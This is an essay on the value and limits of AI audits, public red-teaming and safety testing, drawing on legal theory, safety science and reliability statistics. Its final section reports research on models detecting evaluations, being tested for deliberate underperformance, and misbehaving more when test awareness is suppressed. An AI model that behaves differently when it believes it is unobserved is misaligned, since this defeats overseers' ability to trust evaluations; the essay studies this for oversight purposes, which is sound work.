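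Explanations also help people contest decisions, which the EU's highest court has called the main purpose of the right to an explanation in European data protection law. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, point out that the legislation gives no reason why people should be able to contest decisions. They think contestation has instrumental value because it corrects errors, and intrinsic value because it respects the dignity of the people in court. They also cite several scholars who think it is valuable even if it doesn't change the judgment.

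Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish general explanations, which cover how a system works and how people have tested or audited it, from specific ones, which cover how it reached a particular output. Commentators tend to consider specific explanations more useful to someone contesting a decision. An audit can supply only a general one, so it would not give the woman at the bank what she wanted. It may still suit someone whom a model has not yet affected and who wants to know whether it might harm her, because the only decision about her to explain is the company's decision to expose her to the risk.

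Buijsman argues that people need an explanation of the decision, and that a person can use an opaque system for support as long as she can explain what she finally decided. Applied to AI developers, this would mean that a company must explain why it thought its model safe enough to release, but need not explain everything inside the model, which would be impossible at present.

Buijsman also warns against assuming that a procedural safeguard must worsen results. In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with advice from an AI that was 86% accurate, mostly because they kept their own answers when it disagreed. In another, recruiters did worse with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one, because they put in less effort. An accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, and explanations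 may help people judge when to rely on it. So someone who thinks people have a right to explanations can often also defend them as a way to improve decisions.

None of these writers directly defends the intrinsic value of AI audits, so a defence would have to extend arguments they made about other things. Summers, Mashaw and Solum were writing about legal processes, and Colaner and Buijsman about explanations. Kaminski's remark about public accountability comes closest, but she treats audits themselves as mainly instrumental.

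### An argument for audits

The extended argument might run as follows:

1. Whoever imposes a grave risk on other people owes them a justification.
2. The word of whoever imposes the risk does not discharge that duty.
3. Independent and public scrutiny discharges it, or is part of what does.
4. So the scrutiny has worth even when it changes no outcome.

Each step seems reasonable, but the support for them is uneven.

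### Whether imposing a risk creates a duty to justify it

Solum takes seriously a difficulty that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised about claims of this sort. Dworkin separated "bare harm", such as frustration or pain, from "moral harm", the further injury of being treated unjustly. People may dislike decisions that nobody explains to them, but that shows only bare harm. He thought that saying an unexplained decision treats them as things rather than persons merely states the conclusion without arguing for it. Someone who says that a developer *wrongs* people by exposing them to an unexplained risk likewise needs an argument that the harm is moral.

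Solum's answer, for courts, is his theory of legitimacy. A court tells people what to do, and they need a reason to obey even when they think the order is mistaken. The theory doesn't apply directly to a company that releases a dangerous model, because the company doesn't order anyone to do anything. Mashaw's principle about subjecting people to another's will looks more promising, since the company decides how much danger everyone else has to bear. But he meant it as a limit on the state, and the leading AI developers are private companies.

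The state does have a part in the release, however. If the law permits the release, a woman who thinks the model is dangerous may not break into the data centre and switch it off. She has to live with a decision about her safety that she believes is wrong, and she can reasonably ask why she should accept it. Telling her that the company is probably right is no more of an answer than telling Solum's litigant that the court is probably right.

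Legislators might reply that she has already had her say by voting. The legal scholar Robert Bone made a similar objection to the dignitary theory. A state that sets the driving age at sixteen doesn't have to give every fifteen-year-old a hearing. Solum agrees, but says that participation takes different forms in different settings. People participate in lawmaking through voting and free speech, but a court that applies a law to particular people has to hear them. An AI law might forbid companies to release unreasonably dangerous models, and someone would then have to decide whether a particular model is one. An audit is part of that decision, which a past election doesn't settle.

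The duty can't cover every risk. Drivers put pedestrians in danger every day and owe them no personal explanation, perhaps because most pedestrians also drive, or because public rules already limit what drivers may do. The word "grave" is meant to exclude such cases, though people will disagree about which risks are grave. A model that could help someone release a pathogen surely poses a grave risk, but the argument probably doesn't apply to one that sometimes gives poor tax advice.

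### Why the developer's own word is not enough

Solum argues that people can't simply apply the law to themselves because they don't know all the facts, the rules are vague, and everyone is partial to their own interests. An AI developer may know more about its model than anyone else, but "acceptable risk" is vague, and the company profits from a generous reading of it.

Someone who holds the instrumental view can accept all this as a reason to expect errors. To see whether there is also a procedural reason for scrutiny, suppose everyone knew that the company's statements were true and complete. The public would then not need an auditor to confirm how much computing power the company used or how often its safeguards failed. But the company would still be judging how much danger other people should accept, and it has no special authority to settle that for them. So the procedural case for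 an outside check is stronger for judgments about acceptable risk than for facts, although checking facts is a large part of what auditors do.

An auditor also can't supply a justification for the risk, which has to come from whoever is imposing it. If my neighbour keeps explosives in his cellar, an inspector can tell me whether he stores them safely, but only the neighbour can tell me why he keeps them there at all. An auditor can test a company's justification and stop the company from basing it on false claims. But a company that never explains itself hasn't met its duty to the people it puts at risk, even if it has been audited.

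### Whom an audit answers to

In court, fair procedure mainly protects the person whom the court's decision may bind. An audit judges a company, so if we applied court procedure to audits unchanged, the company would have the right to be heard. The auditing plan that Brundage and colleagues proposed already gives the company something like this right, by letting it correct factual errors before the auditor reports. The plan gives the people at risk no comparable role.

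A defender of audits can reply that the public is in a position like that of a party to the case. Solum says a binding decision is legitimate only if people with a substantial interest in it have at least a minimum right to participate. People whom a model endangers have a substantial interest in whether the company may release it. Millions of them can't each question the company's engineers, so the auditor does it on their behalf.

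Solum distrusts this kind of substitution. He considers an argument based on the work of Owen Fiss, who held that the American constitution guarantees people adequate representation of their interests rather than a personal day in court. Solum answers that interests matter only because people do, and people can speak for themselves. He imagines a creditor suing a competent adult. The court bars her from taking part and appoints a guardian, who makes good decisions for her. Solum thinks that if she loses and knows the court has made a mistake, she has good reason to reject the result.

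That case holds only if she could have taken part and there was no compelling reason of cost or competence to exclude her. Such reasons exist when a model threatens millions of people and its safety depends on technical secrets. Rabin (1979), in *Some Thoughts on the Relationship between Fundamental Values and Procedural Safeguards*, also helps the defender. He counts accountability and an adequate explanation among the basic values of due process, and suggests that a more modest procedure than an adversarial hearing might protect them, such as one in which an agency gives notice of a proposal and people comment on it. A regulator could similarly publish the company's case for release along with the auditor's criticisms, and invite objections before deciding.

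An auditor can represent the public only if the public has some power over the auditor. If the company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and is the only one to read the report, it is hard to see how the auditor represents anybody else. Such an audit may still find a dangerous flaw and lead the company to fix it, which is all the instrumental view requires, but the company has not answered to the people it puts at risk.

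The instrumental and procedural views differ on whether audit reports should be public. A company might show an auditor more if the report would stay secret, and a published list of unfixed flaws could help attackers, so someone who cares only about preventing harm may prefer secrecy. Someone who holds the procedural view would accept secrecy for the details of an attack but would want the public to see the conclusions and the reasons for them. Full disclosure to a regulator is a middle case. The regulator acts for the people at risk, so the company answers to them indirectly, provided the regulator is answerable to them.

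### Public red-teaming as participation

The public can take a more direct part by testing the systems themselves. In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, could try to make chatbots from several leading AI companies misbehave. People defend such exercises partly as democratic participation. Members of the public can test for problems that worry them, including some that a company's staff might never have thought of. They can also learn something about the risk without relying on the company or an auditor.

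Solum argues that a right to speak is not meaningful if the proceeding is set up so that nothing the speaker says can affect the result. In OpenAI's exercises with outside experts, the company's own staff decide what to change. If a public exercise worked the same way, participants would help the company with its testing but have no say over what it does next. They would have more say if the company had to respond publicly to what they found, or if a regulator could delay the release until it did.

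Participants are also unlikely to be typical of the people at risk. Visitors to a hacker convention have the time, the money and an interest in breaking software. They can also spend the whole event testing a model without getting to ask the company's managers why they judged its safeguards good enough for release. So public red-teaming can widen the search for flaws without making anyone answerable for them. It would have a better claim to be democratic if the managers took questions from the participants at the end.

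### Scrutiny that changes nothing

If the argument is right, scrutiny has worth even when it changes no outcome. Louis Kaplow, a legal economist, suspected that claims like this are really about outcomes. Solum recounts Kaplow's observation that one seldom hears winners complain that they never got their day in court. Perhaps losers object to the procedure only because they think a hearing would have changed the result. One could say the same about audits. If a model does no harm for ten years, few people will complain that nobody audited it.

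Solum replies that a theory of fair procedure has to satisfy the losers, because they are the ones asked to accept a mistake. When people are put at risk, nobody knows beforehand who the losers will be, so everyone exposed is in a position to ask for reasons. If few people complain afterwards, it may be only because the people exposed were lucky.

Kaplow also asked whether anyone would value a hearing that they knew could not affect the decision. Solum concedes that they wouldn't, and shouldn't. But he says that although the value of participation depends on its possible effects, it doesn't consist only of them. A hearing must be able to change the decision, but even when it doesn't, it gives the loser a reason to accept the result. By the same reasoning, an audit that clears a model can have procedural worth, but only if a bad finding could have stopped or changed the release.

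Solum's concession is hard to reconcile with his Star Chamber. That tribunal never errs, so the defendant's words could change its decision only by causing a mistake. If participation must be able to influence the decision, it's odd to insist on it where its only possible influence is bad. The infallible instrument in the removal test raises the same problem. An audit run alongside the instrument could not improve on its verdict, so a defender of participation would have to either call the audit an empty ceremony or want the auditors to have the power to overrule a correct answer.

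Answerability holds up better here than participation does. People often want an explanation for something that can no longer be changed, such as an accident. Even with the instrument's certificate, they could want the company to explain why it was willing to build something so dangerous. This is probably the strongest reply to someone who thinks that nothing would be missing. But a public hearing might provide that explanation better than an audit would.

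If that is right, audits have constitutive rather than intrinsic value, because they matter as part of making a company answerable. They lose that value if the company picks an auditor it can influence, or hides or ignores the report. Other practices could also be part of making a company answerable, so the procedural argument supports a duty to be answerable more firmly than it supports audits in particular.

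The audit also has to be reasonably competent. Bone, in *Justifying Procedural Reform*, a draft book about civil courts, warns against treating every benefit of an institution as its purpose. One benefit of courts is that they give citizens a public place to stand up to powerful opponents. But if judges got liability wrong 70% of the time, he thinks no sensible person would keep the courts for that benefit, since a coin flip would be more accurate. He still believes that courts must respect fair procedure even when it makes them somewhat worse at enforcing the law. An audit that was usually wrong would fail in a similar way. It would give the public false reasons for accepting a risk, so it would not meet the company's obligation to them.

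It is harder to say how much the procedural worth of a competent audit should count against other things. In work on mass injury lawsuits, David Rosenberg treated the wish for an individual hearing as a taste that people would give up for cheaper products. Solum objects that this assumes there is no right to a hearing, which is the point in dispute. Rosenberg's argument is even weaker for AI, because many of the people at risk are not customers and would not benefit from lower prices.

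Many people at risk would give up an audit if a company could spend the same money on a safeguard that was certain to prevent more harm. Someone who holds the procedural view can agree with them, since even Solum wants procedures to strike a reasonable balance between costs and benefits. But the company would still owe those people its reasons for thinking the safeguard was the better use of the money.

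## The sceptical view that audits can reassure without protecting

Both the instrumental and the procedural defence assume that auditors are capable and have wide access, and that companies have to respond to their findings. Sceptics think that real audits will often fail to meet these conditions, for predictable reasons. A company needs regulators, customers and investors to believe that it is safe. Convincing them often costs less than making its products safer, and a favourable audit helps to convince them.

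Sceptics also worry about valuing audits for their own sake. A government that wants audits only because they prevent harm has a reason to check whether they do, but one that values the procedure itself may be satisfied as long as audits take place. Audits can then become a routine that everyone follows correctly but nobody expects to reveal anything.

### Why organisations adopt procedures that do little

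In a classic 1977 article on formal structure as "myth and ceremony", the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that many organisations adopt departments, rules and programmes because people expect a respectable organisation to have them. A factory without a safety department would look negligent, even if the department would have prevented no accidents. Organisations that meet such expectations gain legitimacy, which helps them raise money and survive, whether or not the new structure improves their work.

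The official rules may also get in the way of the work. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations cope by "decoupling" the rules from the work. Staff work differently from how the manual describes, while everyone assumes in good faith that practice matches it. Because close inspection would reveal the gap, Meyer and Rowan expected such organisations to keep inspection to a minimum.

A searching audit would therefore threaten the ceremony, but an audit can also become part of it. *The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting professor Michael Power, describes how auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could not watch all that work, so they mostly examined each organisation's own systems for controlling it. For example, an auditor might confirm that a hospital has a procedure for reviewing mistakes, and a record of every review, without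 asking whether the doctors learned anything. Organisations responded by producing the records that auditors needed. Power thought this could go wrong if the records had little to do with the work, or if the audit changed the work so that staff concentrated on whatever left a record.

Power also observed that failed audits rarely discredit auditing. When a company collapses soon after a favourable audit, people tend to blame the auditor or the standard and call for more auditing. This doesn't prove that their faith in audits is misplaced, since people also reasonably respond to a bridge collapse by asking for better bridges.

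### Safety work and the safety of work

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, apply similar ideas to accident prevention. They use "the safety of work" to mean the prevention of injury, and "safety work" to mean activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as writing risk assessments. An organisation can do a lot of safety work without preventing many injuries.

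Rae and Provan argue that safety work is primarily a performance. Because the safety of work is extremely hard to measure or demonstrate, organisations present evidence of safety work instead. A site manager has no way to show accidents that never happened, so she might point to 400 completed checklists. She may sincerely believe that the checklists prevent accidents.

Some people who do safety work seem unsure what it is for. In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative, social and visible tasks, and often couldn't state an objective for them. When their advice conflicted with line managers' objectives, those objectives took priority. A task can be useful even if the person doing it can't explain why, but that person is unlikely to notice if it stops being useful.

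A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad, 2020) reports that industries including aviation, rail and nuclear power rely on safety cases or their equivalents as the central confirmation that a system is safe, but that there is little or no research on whether safety cases make systems safer. Some of the early researchers on safety cases co-wrote a 2016 review that said such research was still needed, twenty years after the academic discussion began. This lack of research should make regulators less confident that safety cases work, but it isn't evidence that they fail.

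Comcare's session for regulators, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, raised the same problem about workplace inspection. Regulators often try to influence frontline work indirectly, by regulating management systems, and Provan and Rae asked what evidence regulators rely on for this approach. A law that requires checks on whether an AI developer has followed its own safety policy is also indirect, and its supporters face the same question.

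### How goal displacement happens

Goal displacement happens when passing a check replaces the purpose the check was meant to serve, and it can happen even if nobody intends it. Suppose a regulator wants AI developers to fix the dangerous behaviour that their own testers report. An auditor can't easily judge whether each repair worked, so she scores the company on a measurable proxy, the share of testers' warnings that staff close within 30 days.

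In the first year, staff close 60 of 100 warnings on time and properly fix the problem in 50 of those cases. The score of 60% is a reasonable guide to how much they have repaired. The company then ties managers' bonuses to the score. In the second year, staff close 95 of 100 warnings on time, but they hurry and properly fix the problem in only 40 of those cases. Anyone who relies on the score, which has risen from 60% to 95%, will conclude that the company has become much safer, even though the number of proper repairs has fallen by a fifth.

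Blewett and O'Keeffe, in *Weighing the pig never made it heavier*, studied audits of workplace health and safety systems in South Australia. They identified five kinds of failure, in addition to familiar problems such as honest mistakes and fraud:

- Workers do not take part in the audit.
- Staff produce paperwork for the sake of the audit.
- The audit score displaces the goal.
- People are confused about the audit's criteria.
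- Auditors lack independence and skill.

These failures can reinforce one another. The developer's testers know which warnings matter most, so if nobody consults them, the auditor may choose a poor measure. If the criteria are unclear, managers will protect themselves by documenting everything. The paperwork takes time away from repairs, and the score rewards staff for closing warnings quickly. A skilled and independent auditor might still reopen a sample of closed warnings and discover that many of the repairs don't work, but one who lacks the skill or hopes to be hired again may just record the 95%.

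Blewett and O'Keeffe conclude that preparing for audits had distracted organisations from making workplaces healthy and safe, and that auditing had become a ritual. They make the milder recommendation that people should at least treat such audits with caution.

Red-teaming can suffer from a similar problem. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites a warning from older work on red-teaming that people may reveal less about possible weaknesses when the exercise is treated as an audit. A team that wants to find flaws should welcome a successful attack, but if the attack counts as a failed test, the developer's staff have a reason to steer the red team towards the parts of the system they expect to hold up.

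### The charge that audits do nothing

Critics often fail to distinguish three charges against audits: that they do nothing, that they do harm by giving false assurance, and that they shield powerful companies from stronger rules. Each charge needs its own evidence, because one can be true of an audit when the others are not.

To show that an audit does nothing, a critic would have to establish that audited companies behave no better than they would have without it. An audit that finds no flaws may still have deterred bad behaviour. The best evidence would come from comparing similar companies that did and did not expect an audit. Failing that, a critic could trace what happened to each flaw that the auditors found.

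Feffer and colleagues tried to trace the results of six red-teaming exercises that organisations had described publicly, including tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. They wanted to know whether red-teaming is, in the words of their subtitle, a "silver bullet or security theater". Security theater is a common name for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. Every exercise uncovered problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Organisations shared specific examples of the findings in only half of the cases. There was no standard for reporting repairs, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had dealt with the problems.

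The results also depended heavily on who did the testing. Crowdsourced testers spent roughly 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept repeating one kind of attack because it was easy, so harder attacks may have gone untested. Experts had more freedom, and in two cases their testing lasted six or seven months. Feffer and colleagues also point out that a company's own red team has conflicting interests and so may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who might recommend it usually have no power to make it happen.

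Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 research papers and found no agreement on what red-teaming is. Sixty-nine of the papers dealt only with risks whose definition and seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with risks that nearly everyone agrees are unacceptable, such as leaking private information. They think this emphasis diverts attention from the second kind of risk.

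This evidence does not show that red-teaming is useless. In all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Developers released the model in every case, as we would expect whether they ignored the findings or fixed every serious flaw first. Feffer and colleagues call the tests "necessary but perhaps insufficient", and they allow that companies may do effective work behind closed doors. They say only that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on theater. Their cases date from 2023 or earlier, so they are better evidence of how red-teaming began than of how developers test models now.

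In a more theoretical paper, *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue that companies made their safety claims acceptable through the routines they built around testing, rather than through what the tests could establish. They explain why tests can't guarantee safety by comparing AI models with ordinary software. A program with just 30 independent yes-or-no branches has 2³⁰ possible paths, more than a billion, so testers can try only some of them and have to make assumptions about the rest. The problem is at least as bad for language models, because they accept a vast range of inputs.

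This is a good reason not to treat a pass as a guarantee, but a test can be worth running even if it guarantees nothing, as the earlier red-team example showed. Spelda and Stritecky therefore support the claim that tests mislead people more than the claim that tests are useless.

### The charge of false assurance

A useless audit wastes money, and it does harm if someone trusts it and takes less care as a result. In a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, a policy organisation, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu called a version of this problem "audit-washing". They warned that inadequate audits, or audits without clear standards, could falsely assure people that a company was complying with laws and norms, and so help to excuse the practices that the audits should have exposed. They wanted any audit requirement to specify who conducts the audit, what they examine, and why and how they do it.

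In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) say that current approaches to AI auditing "can be actively harmful". They argue that internal audits easily become "safety-washing" and that outside audits are better but need credible standards. They think that when the industry writes the standards or performs the audits itself, the results lack credibility and undermine other efforts. They still consider auditing a promising way to manage AI's risks, and they propose creating boards to set its standards.

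To prove that false assurance did harm, a critic would have to show that people relied on the audit. In the earlier calculation, the harm arose because the developer dropped a safeguard after a pass. Evidence of reliance could be that, after a favourable report, the developer cut its own testing, a hospital bought the model without checking it, or a regulator cancelled an inspection. The critic would also need some reason to think that whoever relied on the report would have been more careful without it.

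Bateman, writing for the New Zealand magazine *Safeguard*, reports that Ben Hutchinson's research found workplace safety audits were poor at detecting the weak signals that precede disasters and served more as a source of comfort. That is worrying, but evidence of comfort is not quite enough to show that audits put people in more danger, because a manager who feels comforted may still keep every precaution.

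The charge that audits give false assurance is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that they are an obvious formality, because an audit that everybody knows is a formality can hardly mislead them. People are more likely to rely on an audit that looks rigorous, so if two audits are equally bad at finding flaws, the one that looks more rigorous is probably more dangerous. A government could therefore make matters worse by giving auditors licences and an official seal without improving their methods.

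### The charge that audits shield the powerful

The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute coined the phrase "procedural fetishism" for an excessive faith in procedural safeguards. She set out the argument in *Against Procedural Fetishism* (2023) and adapted it in a later chapter, *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, where she argues that people have come to believe safeguards for AI are "inherently valuable" and tame power. Her criticism therefore applies directly to the procedural view.

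Zalnieriute traces the mistake to an analogy between technology companies and states. Fair procedure restrains governments, so scholars who noticed that companies had acquired similar power proposed similar restraints, including testing, audits and impact assessments. She thinks debate over how to design these safeguards has crowded out larger questions, such as how much power AI companies should have and how they treat the workers and poorer countries whose labour and resources they use.

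Procedures also let officials look neutral, because officials can appear to regulate a practice without prohibiting it. Zalnieriute accuses courts of doing this with mass surveillance, by asking for better safeguards while avoiding the question of whether the surveillance is necessary. Her corporate example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. She thinks the main purpose of such reforms is to make the company look just, whether or not its policies change. She also cites psychological research which found that people's sense of justice depends more on the procedure than on the outcome. A company might exploit this by adding a review process to a harmful policy.

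Defenders of procedure can partly answer the sceptics, because Solum had already denied that people's satisfaction with a process makes it just. But a company that wants to avoid stricter laws may only need people to be satisfied with the process.

This charge could be true even of an excellent audit. Auditors might find every flaw in a model even though the law requiring the audit had taken the place of a ban on building such models. To prove it, a critic would have to show that a stronger rule had a real chance of passing and that the audits displaced it. The evidence might be lobbying records in which companies offer to accept audits in exchange for the removal of a limit, or statements by legislators that they dropped a limit because audits made it unnecessary. It isn't enough to show that audits and weak limits often occur together, because legislators who lack the votes for a limit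 may settle for an audit.

Audits could also make stronger rules more likely. According to the Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, companies' disclosures would give legislators evidence for better rules later, whereas Zalnieriute expects procedures to delay political change. Both predictions could be right, but in different countries. Some limits also need audits to work. For example, a ban on releasing models above a certain level of danger achieves little unless somebody competent measures the danger. Zalnieriute accepts that procedural safeguards have a "valuable role" in making automated decisions accurate and fair. She wants binding obligations as well, and proposes prohibitive laws, an international treaty on data privacy, and breaking up and taxing AI companies.

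Bagley (2019), in *The Procedure Fetish*, describes how procedure can also protect the powerful by exhausting the regulator. Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, was writing about the strict procedures American agencies must follow before they act. Lawyers usually defend these as a way to keep agencies legitimate and stop special interests from capturing them. Bagley thinks they serve those aims less directly than lawyers assume, and may make agencies less legitimate and easier to capture. His summary of the article in Notice & Comment points out that Republican politicians backed bills adding procedure because they knew it would hamstring the agencies. In a shorter version for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, he complains that people can defend almost any procedure with "gauzy claims about legitimacy and accountability", since nobody can prove that relaxing it would do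 no damage.

An audit law mainly burdens companies, so Bagley's argument applies only to the extent that the law also makes work for the regulator. Suppose an agency has 10,000 staff hours a year, and the law requires it to spend 100 hours reviewing each of 80 audit reports. It then has 2,000 hours left for investigating complaints and taking companies to court. If it must also finish its review before it can order a company to withdraw a model, a dangerous model may stay on sale for months. The agency's records of staff time and delays would help to show whether this was happening, so this claim is easier to test than one about laws that never passed. An audit law could also free the agency's staff for other work, if private auditors do what the agency would otherwise have done itself.

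### Whether corrupt audits discredit sincere ones

Defenders of the procedural view can accept most of the sceptics' evidence. People condemn show trials because they know what a fair trial would involve. Defenders can likewise condemn ritual audits for lacking the answerability that would make an audit worth having.

The five failures also don't obviously come from valuing audits for their own sake. The managers who chase a 95% score want their bonuses, and the company wants a certificate to show customers. They value the audit as a means to something other than safety. Someone who thinks a company should answer to the people it puts at risk has good reason to object to a report that nobody reads.

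This defence shows that sincere audits still have value, but a legislature deciding whether to require audits has to consider the kind it is likely to get. If nine in ten became rituals, the value of the tenth would be a weak reason to require them all. The sceptic only has to show that audits strongly tend to become rituals, and the defender has to explain what would counteract that tendency.

Rae and Provan suggest a different defence, that safety work can be useful even when it does not make work safer. It may help an organisation make sense of safety in an uncertain world. It also helps the organisation convince others that it is doing enough, and it needs their confidence to carry on its main business. Both benefits are instrumental, so they do not show that safety work is valuable for its own sake.

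Reassurance mainly benefits the organisation being audited. Sceptics say audits help AI developers convince the public that dangerous models are safe. But a developer whose models are safe enough also needs a way to show it, and the public may lose useful products if it can't. An audit can honestly show this only if a dangerous model would have been less likely to pass.

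## Whether the effect on rare disasters can be measured

Comparing companies that expect audits with similar companies that don't could show whether audits prevent minor failures. The same comparison would take centuries for catastrophes, so people have to rely on other measures, which can mislead them.

### Three classes of outcome

Some outcomes of an audit are easy to measure, such as how many flaws a developer fixed after a red team reported them, or how long skilled attackers need to break a safeguard before and after the developer strengthens it. These figures depend on how hard the testers try. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK government test in which AI models attacked simulated computer networks. Letting the models process ten times as much text improved their performance by up to 59%, and they were still improving at the highest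 limit. A claim that a safeguard held for ten hours therefore means little unless the testers say who attacked it and with what resources. Those details also let other testers repeat the measurement.

People know other outcomes only through a proxy, such as near misses or test scores. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an AI company's safety policy as relying on such proxies. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so the company infers it from indicators such as the model's performance on dangerous tasks. The measurement is reliable if different evaluators reach the same answer, and valid if that answer reflects the real risk. It can easily be reliable without being valid. Ten laboratories might agree that a model scores 40% on a virology exam without knowing whether such a model could help someone start an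 epidemic.

Catastrophes belong to a third class of outcomes, those that nobody can observe in time. A government would have to wait for many catastrophes to learn how often they happen and whether audits make them rarer, but it has to decide about audits now.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose testers run a system n times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, the testers look for the value of p that would make such a record only 5% likely:

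(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than 1% of the time. To bring the bound down to one in a million, they need three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million trials if the system fails once. One in a million is not a very strict standard, because a model that answered 100 million requests a day would still fail 100 times a day at that rate.

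Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that a system on a civil airliner have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

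They imagine an observer who starts with no opinion about how often a program fails, and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failure. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. For the observer to give the program an even chance of running another billion hours without failure, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years on one machine.

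Someone who is confident after a much shorter test must have been confident beforehand. The developer's record could justify some of that confidence, but probably not enough. If a method of development has produced a safe enough product in all n attempts, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten leave a one in twelve chance of failure. To count those successes, somebody would also already need to know that the earlier products were extremely safe. A regulator who wanted to trust an auditing method because of its record would have the same difficulty.

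*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but also says that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and denied that they had ever proposed a fixed numerical limit. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so it had become more important to know whether the tests themselves could be trusted. The same is true of language models. A large developer can presumably afford three million short prompts, but three million week-long agent trials would be much harder to afford.

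The trials also have to resemble real use, and the system has to stay the same throughout. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that repairing one fault can introduce another, and that the only way to rule this out seemed to be another long run without failures. Strictly speaking, a developer that updates its model every month has to restart its count of failure-free trials every month.

### How long a comparison of firms would take

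Even a perfect estimate of a model's failure rate would not show how much the audit contributed. For that, we need to compare audited firms with unaudited ones. Suppose that 1% of unaudited firms cause a disaster in any given year, and that audits halve this. (Both figures are invented.) The number of firm-years needed in each group is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

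Here p₁ is 0.01 and p₂ is 0.005. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of announcing an effect that doesn't exist to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The study would then need about 4,700 firm-years in each group, which would take about 940 years with five firms in each.

Over that time, we would expect 47 disasters at the unaudited firms and 23 or 24 at the audited ones. Researchers would therefore need to observe about 70 disasters, and this number hardly changes if disasters are rarer. If the rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, observing that many would take about 9,400 years. More effective audits would shorten the study, but even if they prevented every disaster, it would still require nearly 800 firm-years in each group, or about 160 years.

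People would learn very little from a study short enough to finish in their lifetimes. Even if audits halve the risk, a 20-year study with five firms in each group has about a 22% chance of recording no disasters at all, and about an 18% chance of recording more disasters among the audited firms than the unaudited ones. Newspapers would probably report the second result as proof that audits had failed.

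The calculation also rests on optimistic assumptions: that firms don't learn from one another's disasters, that careful firms are no more likely to choose audits than careless ones, and that AI remains much the same for nine centuries. If the law required every firm to have an audit, there would be no unaudited firms to compare them with.

### Models that recognise tests

Researchers can't wait for disasters, so they test models for dangerous behaviour. The results are informative only if models behave the same way in tests as they do elsewhere, but models can often detect when they are being tested.

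*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mix of records from tests and real use and asked which were which. It scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice, because they asked the models outright. They did not measure whether models act on what they notice.

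Models mention suspecting a test less often when nobody asks. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, examined hazardous tasks where the model's reasoning was visible. Models suspected a test in 19% of cases when they responded only once, and in 6% when they acted step by step and saw the results. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely voiced this suspicion in its tests, but says they likely sometimes notice a test without saying so.

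The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. In *SayDo*, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of cases where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This doesn't prove that suspicion made it more careful, because the less dangerous tasks may have looked more artificial. In one case, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test, guessed that it was supposed to pour a liquid, and poured it despite the hazard.

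OpenAI's playbook describes how Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly, although 52% of the samples showed signs that it recognised the kind of test it was in. However, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that when Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal workings to suppress its awareness of being tested, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. Because Anthropic changed the awareness directly, this is better evidence of causation than the DeepSeek figures.

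For common behaviour, the resulting error may be tolerable. If a model acted unsafely 39% of the time in real use but only 24% of the time when it recognised a test, and it recognised a fifth of its tests, testers would measure a rate of 36%. For rare disasters, however, a model that misbehaved only when it was confident that nobody was testing it could pass all three million trials. The bound of 3/n would then be correct for tests but give no information about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

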